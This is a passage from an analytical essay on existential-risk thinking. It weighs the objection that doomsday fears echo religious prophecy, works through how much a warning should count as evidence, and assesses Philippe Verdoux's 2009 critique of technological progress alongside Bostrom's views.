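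The obvious reply is that where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. Someone may fear fire because of a childhood nightmare and still live in a house with faulty wiring. The long record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because of an observation selection effect. No one would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so all the predictions on record would be false whether the danger had been large or small.

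Bostrom extended the comparison with religion in a note to the 2013 paper. He suggested that people in earlier centuries may not have been unreasonable, given what they knew, to believe in a religious doomsday and to think that prayer or the persecution of witches might prevent it. This is consistent with his view that a risk depends on the evidence available at the time. It also means that a sincere and even reasonable fear of the end of the world can lead people to do terrible things for nothing, which is a strong reason to be careful.

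The objection also affects how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose you think a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and people would warn about it 90% of the time if it were. If they would warn about it only 9% of the time when it wasn't real, hearing the warning should raise your estimate to 53%. If people are so fond of apocalyptic stories that they would raise a false alarm 60% of the time, the warning should raise your estimate only to 14%.

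Hughes and Rayner gave reasons to think that false alarms are common. If they are, intelligent people's worry is weak evidence of danger, and their warnings should be judged almost entirely on the evidence they can produce. This doesn't affect an estimate based on craters, but it gives readers much less reason to trust the median guess of people who had chosen to attend a four-day conference about catastrophe.

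### Verdoux on progress

Philippe Verdoux made a different kind of criticism in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), which appeared in the same journal as Bostrom's 2002 paper. He accepted most of what Bostrom had said about existential risk and used it to attack the belief that technology had made human life better.

Verdoux first counted the kinds of existential risk. Bostrom had listed 23, nearly all of them products of technology, while only one or two had existed before 1945. The number would grow between 12 and 23 times in the century from 1945 to 2045. Verdoux admitted that more kinds of risk do not necessarily mean more risk, so he also compared published probabilities, and saw a clear upward trend. The danger from asteroids was negligible, Kennedy had put the chance of nuclear war at between a third and a half, and Leslie, Bostrom and Rees had given 30%, 25% and 50%.

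Neither argument works very well. The number of categories depends on how one divides the list, and four of the 23 are just "something unforeseen". If one adds the six natural dangers that Bostrom left out as too unlikely, and counts natural disease as an old risk, the total rises from 8 to 29, less than a fourfold increase.

The probabilities cover different outcomes and periods, so they do not form a trend. Verdoux added a 100-year period to Bostrom's figure and, like much of the press, read Rees's as the probability of extinction.

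Verdoux then suggested that existential risk might be growing exponentially, because the technologies that cause it were. But a probability cannot grow exponentially for long. A 1% risk that doubled every decade would reach 64% after 60 years and could not double again.

His argument about history is better. He wrote that people who believe in progress count the problems that technology solves and forget to ask where those problems came from. Kurzweil had discussed building police nanobots, or "blue goo", to protect the world from grey goo. If they worked, people would be about as safe as they are today, when there is no grey goo, but they would need an expensive defence system to stay that way. Similarly, early supporters of the petrol car argued that it would reduce pollution by ridding the streets of horse manure.

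This shows that not every solution is a gain, but some clearly are. Bostrom told the Oxford conference that life expectancy had risen from 18 years in the Bronze Age to 64, according to Reason. The conference survey implied a constant extinction risk of 0.23% a year. For someone who would otherwise live to exactly 64, that risk takes away about four and a half years on average, roughly a tenth of the gain since the Bronze Age. Even on the field's own gloomy figures, most people alive today are better off. Verdoux's case becomes much stronger if one also counts the future generations who would never exist.

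Verdoux thought the transhumanist plan of redesigning both the world and ourselves was still the safest one available, even though it would make self-destruction more likely. He compared it with carrying on as before, returning to a primitive way of life, and abandoning dangerous technologies, as Joy had proposed. He called his position "rational capitulationism". Bostrom's view was fairly similar. In 2009 he suggested that transhumanists should talk about "technological development" instead of "progress", because greater powers do not necessarily make things better.
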